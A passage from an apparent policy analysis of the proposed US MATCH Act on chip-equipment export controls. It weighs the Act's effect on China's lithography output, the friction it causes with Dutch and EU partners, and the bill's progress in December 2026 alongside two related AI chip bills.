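But for several years, China would lose more machines than it gained. It imported about 45 DUV machines a year from 2021 to 2024, while Aishengna plans to make 20 in 2027. The Act could also slow Aishengna directly, since under the June text the United States would press Japan to refuse most sales of parts to Chinese toolmakers. This differs importantly from the French case, where the blockade protected spinners without taking away their machines. In lithography, the Act would probably reduce China's output well into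 the 2030s, even if it brought independence forward by a year or two.

The deadline could weaken it. At the earlier rate of imports, Chinese fabs would receive about 18 machines in 150 days and 37 in the 300 days that the June text would allow. They would have strong reason to order more, as Chinese buyers of HBM did before the 2024 controls took full effect.

The Act could also damage the cooperation it depends on. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that the Dutch government says it should decide for itself what Dutch companies export, and that the EU's trade commissioner said allies should agree on controls together. JP Morgan estimated that the Act could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. In 1982, President Reagan used sanctions to try to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told them to carry on, and he withdrew the sanctions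 within months. The Netherlands has more reason to cooperate this time, since it already restricts sales to China, but if it resented the Act, it would be a poor partner in a later treaty on AI.

The bill was close to passing in early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Two related bills would go with it, according to Faisal. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Together, the three bills would strengthen every use of chips for governing AI except a treaty.

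Senator Ruben Gallego then said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, as IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to try to stop the bill.
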